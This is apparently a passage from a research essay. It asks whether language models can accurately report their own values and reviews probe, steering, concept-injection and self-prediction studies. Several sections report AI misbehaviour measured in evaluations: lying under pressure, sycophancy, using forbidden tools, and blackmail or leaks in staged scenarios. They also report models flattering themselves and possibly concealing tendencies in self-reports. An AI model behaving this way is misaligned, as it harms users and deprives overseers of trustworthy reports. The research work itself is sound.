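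Sofroniew and colleagues provide a useful template for the fourth test, in which they applied the same directions to the model before and after its training as an assistant. After training, readings for "brooding" and "reflective" were higher, and those for "playful" and "enthusiastic" were lower. The replies changed accordingly. When told that it was basically perfect, the earlier version said it was flattered, while the later one said that such praise made it uncomfortable. The model could already represent all these emotions before the training, but the training changed how active they were when it was about to reply.

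### A probe trained on the model's own choices

In the studies so far, researchers labelled texts, replies or traits and then tested whether the resulting direction affected the model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) started from the models' choices instead. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, drawing the tasks from a pool of 6,000, and gave each task a score that reflected how often it was chosen. They then trained a probe to predict a task's score from the hidden state at the end of its prompt.

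On new tasks, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The topic of a task might explain this, so Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text says but had no part in the choices. This second probe predicted the scores less well. They also tested the Gemma probe on 500 harmful requests paired with harmless ones on the same topics, each followed by a reply that complied. With the default assistant, the Gemma probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher, while the text encoder's probe still scored them lower.

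That reversal is the best evidence in these studies that a probe detects stance as well as topic, because the requests were equally harmful with both personas. But it isn't conclusive, because the wording of a conversation can sometimes produce a reversal by itself. In another test, an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's ratings of true and false statements.

The direction also controls Gemma's choices. When Gilg and colleagues added it to one task and subtracted it from the other, the model's chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1 to 99 percent, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Gilg and colleagues chose which range of strengths to report after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on the range they picked.

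The probe's direction seems to represent what the current persona favors. The evil persona's preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the default assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. That correlation is weak, but it should have been negative if the probe always tracked the assistant's preferences. It would therefore be risky to treat a reading as a permanent fact about the model, though with no persona prompt the reading is about the default assistant. Gilg and colleagues found the same kind of transfer between versions of a Llama model fine-tuned to have different characters, which is a step toward the fourth test.

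| Direction | Affects choices | Active when nobody mentions the value | Tracks the model's own stance | Differs between models that behave differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value probes (Zhang and colleagues) | Partly: choices shift, but only one option involves the value | Partly: in stories that portray it | No: the labels score topic | Not tested |
| Intrinsic value directions (Han and colleagues) | Yes: in dilemmas and games | Partly: some neurons respond to context alone | Unclear: the user's topic may decide what a reply expresses | Not tested |
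| Persona vectors (*The Assistant Axis*, *PERSONA*) | Partly: they change traits shown in replies | Unclear: the prompts behind them ask for the trait | Partly: they follow the persona being played | Partly: they may explain "evil" personas after narrow training |
| Emotion directions (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Yes: even blackmail | Yes: the overdose message names no fear | No: they follow any character | Partly: readings and replies both change with training |
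| Preference direction (Gilg and colleagues) | Yes: in Gemma | Yes: the tasks don't mention preferences | Partly: it follows the current persona | Partly: it transfers between fine-tuned characters |

The preference direction does best, but it measures how much the model favors a task, not why. A task might get a low reading because it is harmful, deceptive or tedious. The direction even separates true statements from false ones, which suggests it is as general as the evaluation heads that moral and non-moral judgments share.

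The toy judge's score is its equivalent of the preference direction. A probe for the score would pass all four tests, since raising the score changes the verdict, the score is there without any talk of harm, it is the toy's own evaluation, and swapping the weights changes it. But no single score reveals the ratio between the weights. A researcher could look for such a ratio behind the preference direction by writing tasks that differ only in how much harm or deceit they involve. If a unit of harm lowered the reading three times as much as a unit of deceit, she would have learned a standard that guides the model's choices. But she would have inferred it from many readings, and the model could produce them all without encoding the ratio anywhere.

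## Do a model's statements about its values describe that model?

A researcher who asks a model how it weighs harm against deceit, instead of testing it on carefully varied tasks, could get a true answer that gives her no information about that particular model. Suppose a factory makes ten toy judges, eight that weigh harm more heavily than deceit and two that do the reverse. All ten contain the same text module, which prints "I weigh harm more heavily than deceit." The sentence is true of eight of the judges, but a buyer can't use it to tell which kind she has, because both kinds print it.

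To find out whether a self-report carries information about the speaker, we need to know how well someone could have predicted the speaker's conduct without it. Nisbett and Wilson made this kind of comparison when they checked readers' explanations against the guesses of people who hadn't read the passages. Language models may be able to make similar guesses about one another, since they have all learned from text about how AI assistants behave.

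### Asking models to predict their own conduct

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often language models did certain things, such as lying under pressure, and compared those rates with each model's predictions of its own behavior. The twelve entries come from six laboratories. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning before it answers.

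The study covers nine evaluations, each divided into conditions, such as different exam subjects or different kinds of pressure. A prediction's score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition gets 0, because its answers don't indicate where the behavior is more common.

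For the simplest question, the model reads a description of a situation and estimates in how many of 100 such situations it would take a certain action. These direct self-reports scored +0.04, averaged over models and evaluations. For another question, the model estimates how often it would put one value before another when the two conflict in the situation. This comes closest to asking for a stated standard, and it scored +0.09. Models did better (+0.22) when they only had to say in which of two situations they were more likely to act. They also did better when they saw the exact test questions and predicted their response to each.

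| What the models are given | Asked about themselves | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Average of what other models say about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The middle column is the generic-subject control, in which the same question is about AI systems in general. Even the best score in the table is well below the +0.53 that Blandfort and Pawar got by averaging the other models' measured rates, without asking any model the question.

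### Why the generic-subject control matters

The sycophancy evaluation shows what would go wrong without this control. A model answers a multiple-choice exam question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The evaluation measures how often the model abandons a correct answer, and each exam subject is one condition.

When Blandfort and Pawar described this situation to Llama-3.3-70B and asked how often it would give in, it answered 0 percent for every subject. When they showed it the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behavior at +0.20. The average correlation over all twelve entries was higher, at +0.37, which by itself might suggest that models have moderate knowledge of their own sycophancy.

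But the same models also estimated how often a capable AI agent would give in on these questions, and those estimates correlated with the models' own conduct at +0.43. So the +0.37 correlation is not evidence of self-knowledge. A model can presumably infer from a question that the wrong option sounds plausible and that most assistants would waver.

The control would hide a model's self-knowledge if the model answered the generic question by imagining what it would do itself, because self-knowledge would then improve both answers. Blandfort and Pawar can largely rule this out, because they also compared each model's predictions with the conduct of every other model. If the predictions drew on self-knowledge, they should match the model's own conduct better than that of other models. When models had seen the exact questions, their predictions about themselves correlated at +0.27 with their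 own conduct and at +0.25 with the conduct of others. The generic answers showed a similarly small advantage.

That comparison is better evidence than the +0.35 for other models' answers. An average of several noisy predictions is usually more accurate than a single one, so the other models would have had an advantage even if each predicted the target slightly less accurately than the target predicted itself.

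Models don't make special use of their own records either. Given their measured rates in some conditions, models scored +0.19 at predicting their rates in the rest, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, scored +0.28. Because Claude Sonnet 4 may be a better forecaster than some of the other models, Blandfort and Pawar also had six of the models read one another's records. They did no better with their own records (+0.24) than with another model's (+0.25).

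Self-predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with conduct after a correction for how the other models behaved. This could come from self-knowledge or from a reading of the questions that the other models' behavior does not reflect. A more direct test subtracts a model's generic answer from its answer about itself. If the word "you" leads the model to use self-knowledge, the difference should be larger where the model departs further from the average model. In four versions of this test, the correlation was between −0.03 and +0.05, and none of the results was clearly different from zero.

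### How much there is to know

A model can have knowledge specific to itself only where its conduct differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's conduct that is its own as

share = 1 − (r / c)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the measurement noise. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The estimate depends on which other models are in the pool, and it may count some variation that no model could report, so Blandfort and Pawar use it mainly to rank the evaluations.

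| Conduct measured | Share specific to the model | Prediction about itself, exact questions | Prediction about AI agents in general, exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions correctly | About 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Picking an answer it believes wrong because it earns more points | About 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | Intermediate | +0.37 | +0.43 |
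| Lying when a prompt presses it to | Intermediate | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| Transferring an airline customer to a human | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Treating applicants differently by demographic group | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Breaking airline policy for an insistent customer | About 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die in staged scenarios | – | +0.18 | +0.27 |

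The exam row has almost no bearing on self-knowledge, because the same subjects are hard for different models. The two airline rows are only weak evidence for self-reports. Much of the conduct in them is specific to the model, and asking the model about itself did better by about 0.2. But both rows come from the same recorded conversations, and each model had only seven test conditions, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so a long exchange would be hard to forecast even with good self-knowledge.

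The row on demographic groups is a fairer test. The models made decisions such as whether to grant loans or parole to applicants who differed in age, race or gender, so the evaluation concerns a recognizable value, equal treatment. It has 33 test conditions, the models saw all the relevant information, and three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to individual models. Yet the two questions tied. Only seven of the twelve entries behaved consistently enough to be scored here, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

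Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, direct self-reports from the frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), which does not rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give somewhat better self-reports, but the trend was not statistically significant. When reasoning improved a model's predictions from the exact questions, its answers about AI agents in general improved too, which suggests that reasoning gave it a better understanding of how assistants generally behave.

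### What changes when the question says "you"

The word "you" consistently makes the answers more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 0.09 when they could see the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 0.07 higher for themselves. This analysis is exploratory because Blandfort and Pawar added it after seeing the test results, but the pattern fits self-flattery better than a general preference for low numbers.

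*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in social dilemmas, games where a player can gain at others' expense. When researchers elicited the models' preferences separately from the games, the models appeared more concerned about other players and the environment than their choices in the games suggested.

Asking a model about AI agents in general, instead of about itself, removes much of the flattery but doesn't make the answers more accurate. On the exam where wrong answers could earn more points, the direct self-reports were 2 percentage points too low on average, while the generic answers were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, the average error was about the same, 25 points for the self-reports and 27 for the generic answers.

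Many of the flattering answers look more like statements of policy than estimates. In a follow-up test with the six smaller models, 72 percent of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of their answers about a typical assistant. A model might reply that it would not do such a thing, but when asked about a typical assistant, it would discuss how training makes assistants defer to confident users and then give a high number.

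A father who is asked how often he would hit his child will also probably say "never", and he may be telling us what he thinks a father must do. His answer could be wrong as a forecast and still express a norm he accepts in Gibbard's sense. A model's answer of zero may likewise be a normative claim in the form of a self-description. If so, it is poor evidence about what the model will do, but some evidence about which standard it would avow. But the avowal doesn't seem specific to the model. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about using forbidden tools, every model gave the same flat denial. On the treatment of demographic groups, the smaller models' self-reports correlated more strongly with one another (+0.74) than with the models' own conduct (+0.35).

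Models might also know their tendencies and conceal them. A list experiment can test for this by asking a respondent only how many items on a list apply to it, so that it never admits to any particular one. The difference between the average counts with and without a sensitive item estimates how often that item applies. In the six smaller models, these estimates did not correlate with conduct. When asked in slang and reassured that models do this all the time, one model gave informative answers about using forbidden tools, but the others did not. These tests make widespread concealment less likely, but Blandfort and Pawar accept that the tests can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. They also couldn't check whether the models recognized the evaluations as tests and behaved better because of it.

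### From conduct to values

The study measures whether models can predict their own conduct. Conduct depends on the situation, ability and competing norms as well as on values, so a model could describe its values correctly and still fail to predict its conduct, as Milgram's subjects might have done.

The scoring widens this gap. To score well on sycophancy, a model has to identify the exam subjects in which it gives in more often. The differences between subjects may depend mostly on its confidence in the material, so a model could correctly say that it generally puts accuracy before agreeableness and still score 0. The question about conflicting values has a similar weakness, because a model can identify the value it usually favors without identifying how the balance shifts between conditions.

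However, the models also often got the overall level wrong. Their self-reports were on average 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and 42 points below for the use of forbidden tools. In the staged blackmail and leak scenarios, models were shown the full set of emails and still almost always put their own rate at or near zero, far below the measured rates. Someone who relied on such statements to decide what to let a model do would be misled, even if the statements reflected values the model sincerely avows.

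The results therefore count most strongly against using self-reports to learn a model's operative standard. If a model could report how it weighs a customer's demands against company policy, for example, it should be able to predict roughly when it will give in. The results leave open whether a model could learn to do this, for instance through fine-tuning on records of its own behavior.

### Preferences that do predict behavior

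Other studies have found that a model's preferences or values do predict what it does. Blandfort and Pawar argue that this earlier work lacked a baseline that doesn't consult the model under test, such as a generic-subject control. This matters more for some studies than for others.

The highest correlations come from the UK AI Security Institute's *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Five frontier models stated which recipient they preferred in every pairing of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they advised a user on which of two recipients to give to. Each model's preferences and advice ranked the recipients almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), although nobody had told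 them to act on their preferences.

The link was much weaker when the behavior was less like the question. Slama and colleagues had the models answer reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a given recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for preferred recipients, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On complex tasks that required many actions, preferences had no detectable effect.

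These findings are compatible with the poor self-predictions, because a model can judge which of two charities is preferable without describing itself. It can compare the charities, then make the same comparison again when a user asks for advice. The toy judge would also give matching answers to "Which act is worse?" and "Which act should I avoid?", although it contains no statement of its weights. The donation results are good evidence that the models have stable operative standards for ranking recipients, but they don't show that the models can describe those standards.

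The refusals even suggest that the models' stated reasons differ from the standards they act on. Three of the models mostly explained their refusals by saying that donating is a personal decision. They gave this reason in 51 to 61 percent of refusals involving the recipients they liked least and in 96 to 99 percent of those involving the recipients they liked most. Yet a donation does not seem to be a more personal decision when the model likes the recipient.

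Showing that the preferences belong to a particular model still requires a generic-subject control. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post that tested similar preferences, found them "generally pretty similar across models". If that is true of donations, a model's ranking would predict other models' advice almost as well as it predicts that model's own.

*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies values rather than donations. Hua and colleagues fitted a statistical model that turns many pairwise comparisons into a ranking of a language model's values. They tested its predictions with Petri, a tool in which one language model probes another in simulated conversations. For most models the results agreed well with the predictions, but the tests covered only a few pairs of values. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values generally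 had no effect on whether it refused them. Hua and colleagues call their post an interim note on a lightly explored topic. Without a generic baseline, the agreement could reflect priorities that most assistants share.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, inferred models' values from their choices. They gave models 3,000 dilemmas in which each option is supported by different values from a list of 16. In one, an AI system must decide whether to report that another AI has faked test results, when reporting it would halt promising trials for dying patients. The values a model's choices favored helped predict how safely it behaved on HarmBench, a test of whether models assist with harmful requests. Among 28 models, those that gave more weight to privacy or truthfulness tended to be safer, and those that gave more weight to care tended to be less safe.

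A shared picture of AI assistants can't explain that result. If every model had only that picture, they would all have the same ranking, and the rankings couldn't predict how the models differ. So the study does provide evidence of values that vary from model to model, even though it had no generic-subject control. The correlations are moderate, around 0.5 or less, and models from the same developer aren't really independent cases.

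But when Chiu and colleagues asked two models to rank these values directly, the rankings didn't match those inferred from the models' choices. The rank correlation between stated and inferred values was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, but neither is evidence that the models described their choices well. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked and first in their choices.

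Part of the mismatch may come from the questions. Chiu and colleagues combined five of them, including "Which should take precedence", which calls for a normative claim, and "In practice, do you act in favor of", which calls for a self-description. A model could sincerely hold that truthfulness should come before privacy and also know that it usually favors privacy. Combining its answers would mix a correct self-description with a standard it states but doesn't usually follow.

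Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on 24 models in *Mind the Gap* and found that the answer options matter even more. When models had to pick one of two values and one of two actions, the correlation between stated values and choices varied widely across models. The researchers then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about values in the abstract, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model, and it rose for many others too. When models could also give such answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few definite choices remained.

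If a model has no settled preference between creativity and adaptability, forcing it to choose makes their order in its stated ranking arbitrary. Some of the gap between models' stated values and their choices therefore comes from the questionnaire, so the low correlations for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are weaker evidence of false self-description than they first appear. The higher correlations also call for caution because they depend on discarding at least 48 percent of the stated answers, and nearly all of them for some models.

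The strong preferences that survive this filter may also be the ones that most assistants share. Mahajan and colleagues found that, with the filter, more capable models' stated values matched their choices better. This could be because more capable models represent their own values more accurately, or because they better predict what assistants in general prioritize. One could test this by checking whether one model's stated values predict another model's choices as well as they predict its own. The same test would work for the donation rankings, because all five models compared the same recipients.

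## Does the reported state cause the report?

A self-report can fit one model better than any other without being caused by the state it describes. Suppose the factory that makes the toy judges looks up each judge's weights in its records and types a true sentence about them into the judge's text module. A buyer who asks her judge what it minds most gets a correct answer about that judge. But if a technician later swaps the two weights, the judge will still print the old sentence. The factory's records account for both the weights and the sentence, but the weights don't affect what the module prints.

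### A fever and a thermometer

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and then describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini can't do. The description most likely imitated the way people describe writing, so Comșa and Shanahan don't count it as introspection.

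They do count a report about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If **z** is the list of scores for the possible tokens and T is the temperature, the model picks with probabilities softmax(**z** / T), so a high T makes unlikely tokens more common. Users set T, and its value is not in the model's input. At a low setting, Gemini answered that its replies had been consistent and focused, so its temperature was probably low. The temperature had affected those replies, which led to the correct answer.

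Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused his report by way of the thermometer, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. For introspection, Song and colleagues therefore require more reliable information about the internal state than a third party could get by any process that uses the same amount of computation or less.

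Gemini's estimate fails this requirement because another model could read the same text. Song and colleagues had four other models write a sentence and judge their own temperature. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. Zakharova, who criticizes such lightweight accounts of introspection, objects that a report based on public text could equally support a judgment about some other system.

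| Report | Does the state cause it? | Does the speaker have access that outsiders lack? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's account of writing its poem | No | No |
| Gemini's estimate of its temperature | Yes, through the text it wrote | No |
| The toy judge's sentence from the factory's records | No | Yes, if the buyer can't see the records |

The last row could have a counterpart in language models. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, discusses the worry that a model might form a parallel structure that merely coincides with a state, and report from that structure. The report would be accurate, but changing the state would not change the report.

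A researcher who wants to learn a model's standard has reason to care about both criteria. If outsiders can identify the standard as well as the model can, she gains nothing by asking the model. If the standard doesn't cause the report, she can't rely on the report once further training changes the standard.

Under these criteria, a moral judgment can easily look like introspection. In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences describing innocent and wrongful acts. The researchers trained a probe on the model's hidden states and used the probe's readings to sort the sentences into two groups. After seeing some labeled examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence. It may have done this by consulting its hidden states, or by noticing that one group contained the wrongful acts. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) shuffled the moral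 labels before training the probe, so that the groups no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always guessing the larger group. This shows that the original success could have come from reading the sentences. The model may still have access to its hidden states, and may have failed only because an arbitrary grouping is hard to learn.

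### Injecting a concept

To test for a causal link directly, a researcher has to change the state while leaving the text alone. Nobody can do this to a person, because a psychologist can't set one particular representation in someone's brain and ask about it. With a language model it only takes steering. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. It works as follows:

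1. The researcher asks the model to tell her about a word, such as "bread", and records the hidden state just before the reply. She subtracts the average hidden state for other words, which leaves a direction for bread.
2. She tells the model that she can inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. In some trials she adds the bread direction to the hidden states at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it. In the control trials she adds nothing.
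4. A second model reads the answers. An answer succeeds if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept.

The order matters in the last step because a model might start writing about bread, notice that this is odd, and infer from its own writing that someone has interfered with it, rather than detecting the interference directly.

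Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 control trials, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey also injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The rate of yes answers didn't rise, so the injections weren't simply making the model more likely to say yes.

These results meet the causal criterion, at least for the successful trials, since only the injection distinguishes those trials from the controls. An observer who saw only the text of the question could not have produced the same reports. But four trials in five failed. In one of them, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept reached the output without the model reporting it.

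Lindsey requires that the state cause the report and that the model internally represent the state as its own, for example as "a thought about love". The second condition is needed because if a researcher stimulates a model until it is bound to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without having registered anything about itself. Lindsey admits that the experiments give only indirect evidence of this internal representation.

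Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to the reasons people give for their conduct. The researcher inserts an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. When asked about it, the model answers that the word was an accident. If the researcher also injects the direction that represents "bread" into the hidden states before that word, the model answers that the word was intended. So the model's account of its intentions depends partly on its earlier hidden states and not only on the text. But the researcher wrote the word in both cases, and the injection made the model claim that it had intended to write it, so a causal link to some internal state doesn't guarantee that the model describes that state correctly.

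### Detecting that something is odd

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Their paper, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, concludes that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When Qwen3-235B reported detecting a thought but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75 percent of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess of Llama 3.1 405B, at 21 percent. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. For example, they might have guessed "cake" when the injected concept was "bread".

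A model steered toward bread tends to talk about bread, so steering can explain its correct guesses even if it doesn't detect what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by replacing the model's usual earlier reply, "Ok.", with the injected word, such as "Bread." This raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, correct naming dropped sharply.

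Their controls also weaken some of the evidence for detection. At many layers, the steered models were as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into another model as into themselves. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real.

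Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect an injection rather than a general oddity. If trials differ only in whether there is an injection, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are either both true or both false, so such trials can't be used to tell which one a model detects. They therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept, without an injection. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. For comparison, Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. The rule would be reliable, and the state would cause the report, but nothing in the system would represent the state as its own.

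Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, answer that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection. If an internal change causes the report by an internal route, and the report doesn't just translate the change into words, they see no reason not to call it introspection. For a question about values, the name matters less than what the report can convey. Detecting an anomaly gives real information that something inside the system has changed, but it doesn't identify what changed.

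### The route from state to answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how an injection leads to a report in Gemma3-27B and found two stages. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to injected directions and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in still later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

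Training strongly affects whether a model reports what it detects. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model whose training stages are public, the ability to tell the difference appeared only when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma detected far more injections.

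| Model | Detects an injection | Detects and names it | Claims one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | About 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each (Lederman and Mahowald) | 54% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 32% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B (Macar and colleagues) | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B without its refusal direction (Macar and colleagues) | 64% | 24% | 7% |

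The last two rows use the same injection strength. They suggest that a model's flat denial is weak evidence that it lacks access to a state, because training may have taught it to deny such access whatever its state.

Zou and colleagues used a task that can be scored without a second model as judge. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials with an injection, compared with 10 percent for guessing among positions. The models had already located these concepts well in earlier trials, so the figures overstate how well they would locate arbitrary concepts. Thirty-two attention heads in the middle layers largely controlled whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select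 which one. When the researchers redirected the later heads' attention to a different position, the models most often reported that position.

This is unusually direct evidence that a state can cause a report about it, but the information may be so easy to get that the report doesn't indicate any wider ability. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* by comparing what a probe can read with what a model can report. They altered the hidden states of one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B read them, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. A linear probe made the same choice from the hidden state at the point where the model would answer.

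| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the probe could easily identify the location, but the model couldn't report it. Before training, when the network's parameters were random, the probe was already right 37 percent of the time, so the architecture alone carries a trace of the change forward. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) also found that probes could recover information about an intervention when the model's verbal reports were unreliable. Even a model that can report one fact that a probe easily reads may be unable to report others.

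Rubin and colleagues' base model did well, while the base model that Macar and colleagues tested could not tell injections from controls. The tasks differ, since Rubin and colleagues' model chose among sentences, which doesn't require deciding whether anything happened. The gap also depended heavily on the setting, and the released model's accuracy was only 38 percent when the change was made at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

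Gurnee and colleagues' paper on the Jacobian lens gives a more general account of which contents a language model can put into words. It argues that these contents, which the lens reads, form a "global workspace", the psychologists' term for a stage at which a content becomes available to many mental processes at once, including speech. The paper's experiment on trained ethical principles suggests that a content can be available for report and also shape behavior when nobody asks about it. Such a state could cause both a verdict and a true account of that verdict. But a word such as "honest" still doesn't specify how much weight the model gives to honesty.

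### Ratings that change what they measure

Injected concepts are artificial, and a model might be better or worse at reporting states that arise in ordinary conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. They trained probes to measure how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model's replies were. After each reply, they asked the model, in a side branch of the conversation, to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. They read the probes over the reply and again just before the rating.

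The ratings were weakly related to the state during the reply. The probe reading before the question explained only 2 percent of the variation in the ratings, even in the combinations of model and state where the two were clearly related. The reading after the question explained 14 percent in the combinations where it was clearly related to the ratings.

Asking the rating question changed the state that Martorell and Bianchi were measuring. Readings taken after the question differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from readings taken at the same point after the user's actual next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the readings just as much, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

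Yet the ratings are causally linked to an internal state. Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations. But the rating is linked to the state at the time of the answer, much as a cold thermometer cools a drop of hot water and then correctly shows the new temperature. Even that link may be weaker than it appears, because the probe may partly be reading the number the model is about to give. The ratings were also unspecific, since only 9 of 32 combinations had a rating more closely related to the probe for the state in question than to any of the other three. Larger models were no more specific, although none of those tested was close to the size of a leading commercial model.

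Unlike a mood, which can change when someone asks about it, a learned value should stay the same. The toy judge still multiplies harm by 3 after a user asks what it minds most. The harder problem for values is whether anything in the model carries information about the weight when the user asks.

### Reporting a weight

Concept injection tests reports about something present at one moment. But a standard is a tendency that appears across many cases, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a tendency may not be represented in any single forward pass (one run through the layers to produce one token). If they are right, a report of a standard has no state to draw on, which might help explain why models predicted their own conduct so poorly.

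The suggestion is plausible for the frequencies they asked about. How often a model gives in to users on history questions depends partly on which questions and users it gets, so it can answer each question without representing that rate.

A weight is different, because a system can use the same weight in every case. The version of the toy judge with a stored table looks up "weight on harm: 3" and uses it each time it judges an act. A general thought can also occur at a particular moment, as when a person briefly thinks that promises always bind. Similarly, each time a language model judges an act, it could form a hidden state representing that harm counts for more than deceit, and use that state to reach its verdict. Blandfort and Pawar's argument therefore gives a reason why a model might not represent its standard, but it doesn't show that a model can't.

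The original toy also multiplies harm by 3 in every run, but only the product appears among its states. For an act with a harm of 0.5, the product is 1.5, and no state records that it came from a weight of 3. A language model's learned parameters may work the same way. They transform one hidden state into the next, and later layers receive only the result. A report that drew on such states could reflect the model's assessment of how bad an act is, but not the weight that produced that assessment.

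Even if a model encodes the weight it gives a consideration whenever it judges an act, it may not encode that weight when someone asks about it. The question "How do you weigh harm against deceit?" doesn't describe an act, so the model may not form the state it would use to reach a verdict. Martorell and Bianchi's results are a warning that a question can put a model into quite a different state from the one the questioner had in mind. An anomaly detector wouldn't help either, because it responds to whatever doesn't fit, and a learned value is part of how the model normally works.

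A system might still work out its weights by trying cases on itself. Suppose the toy judge could imagine acts and run them through its own formula. It would find that an act without deceit becomes unacceptable once harm passes 2/3, and an act with a deceit of 1 once harm passes 1/3. One unit of deceit therefore counts as much as a third of a unit of harm, so harm has three times the weight. The weights cause the report through these two cut-offs, although no single run contained the ratio.

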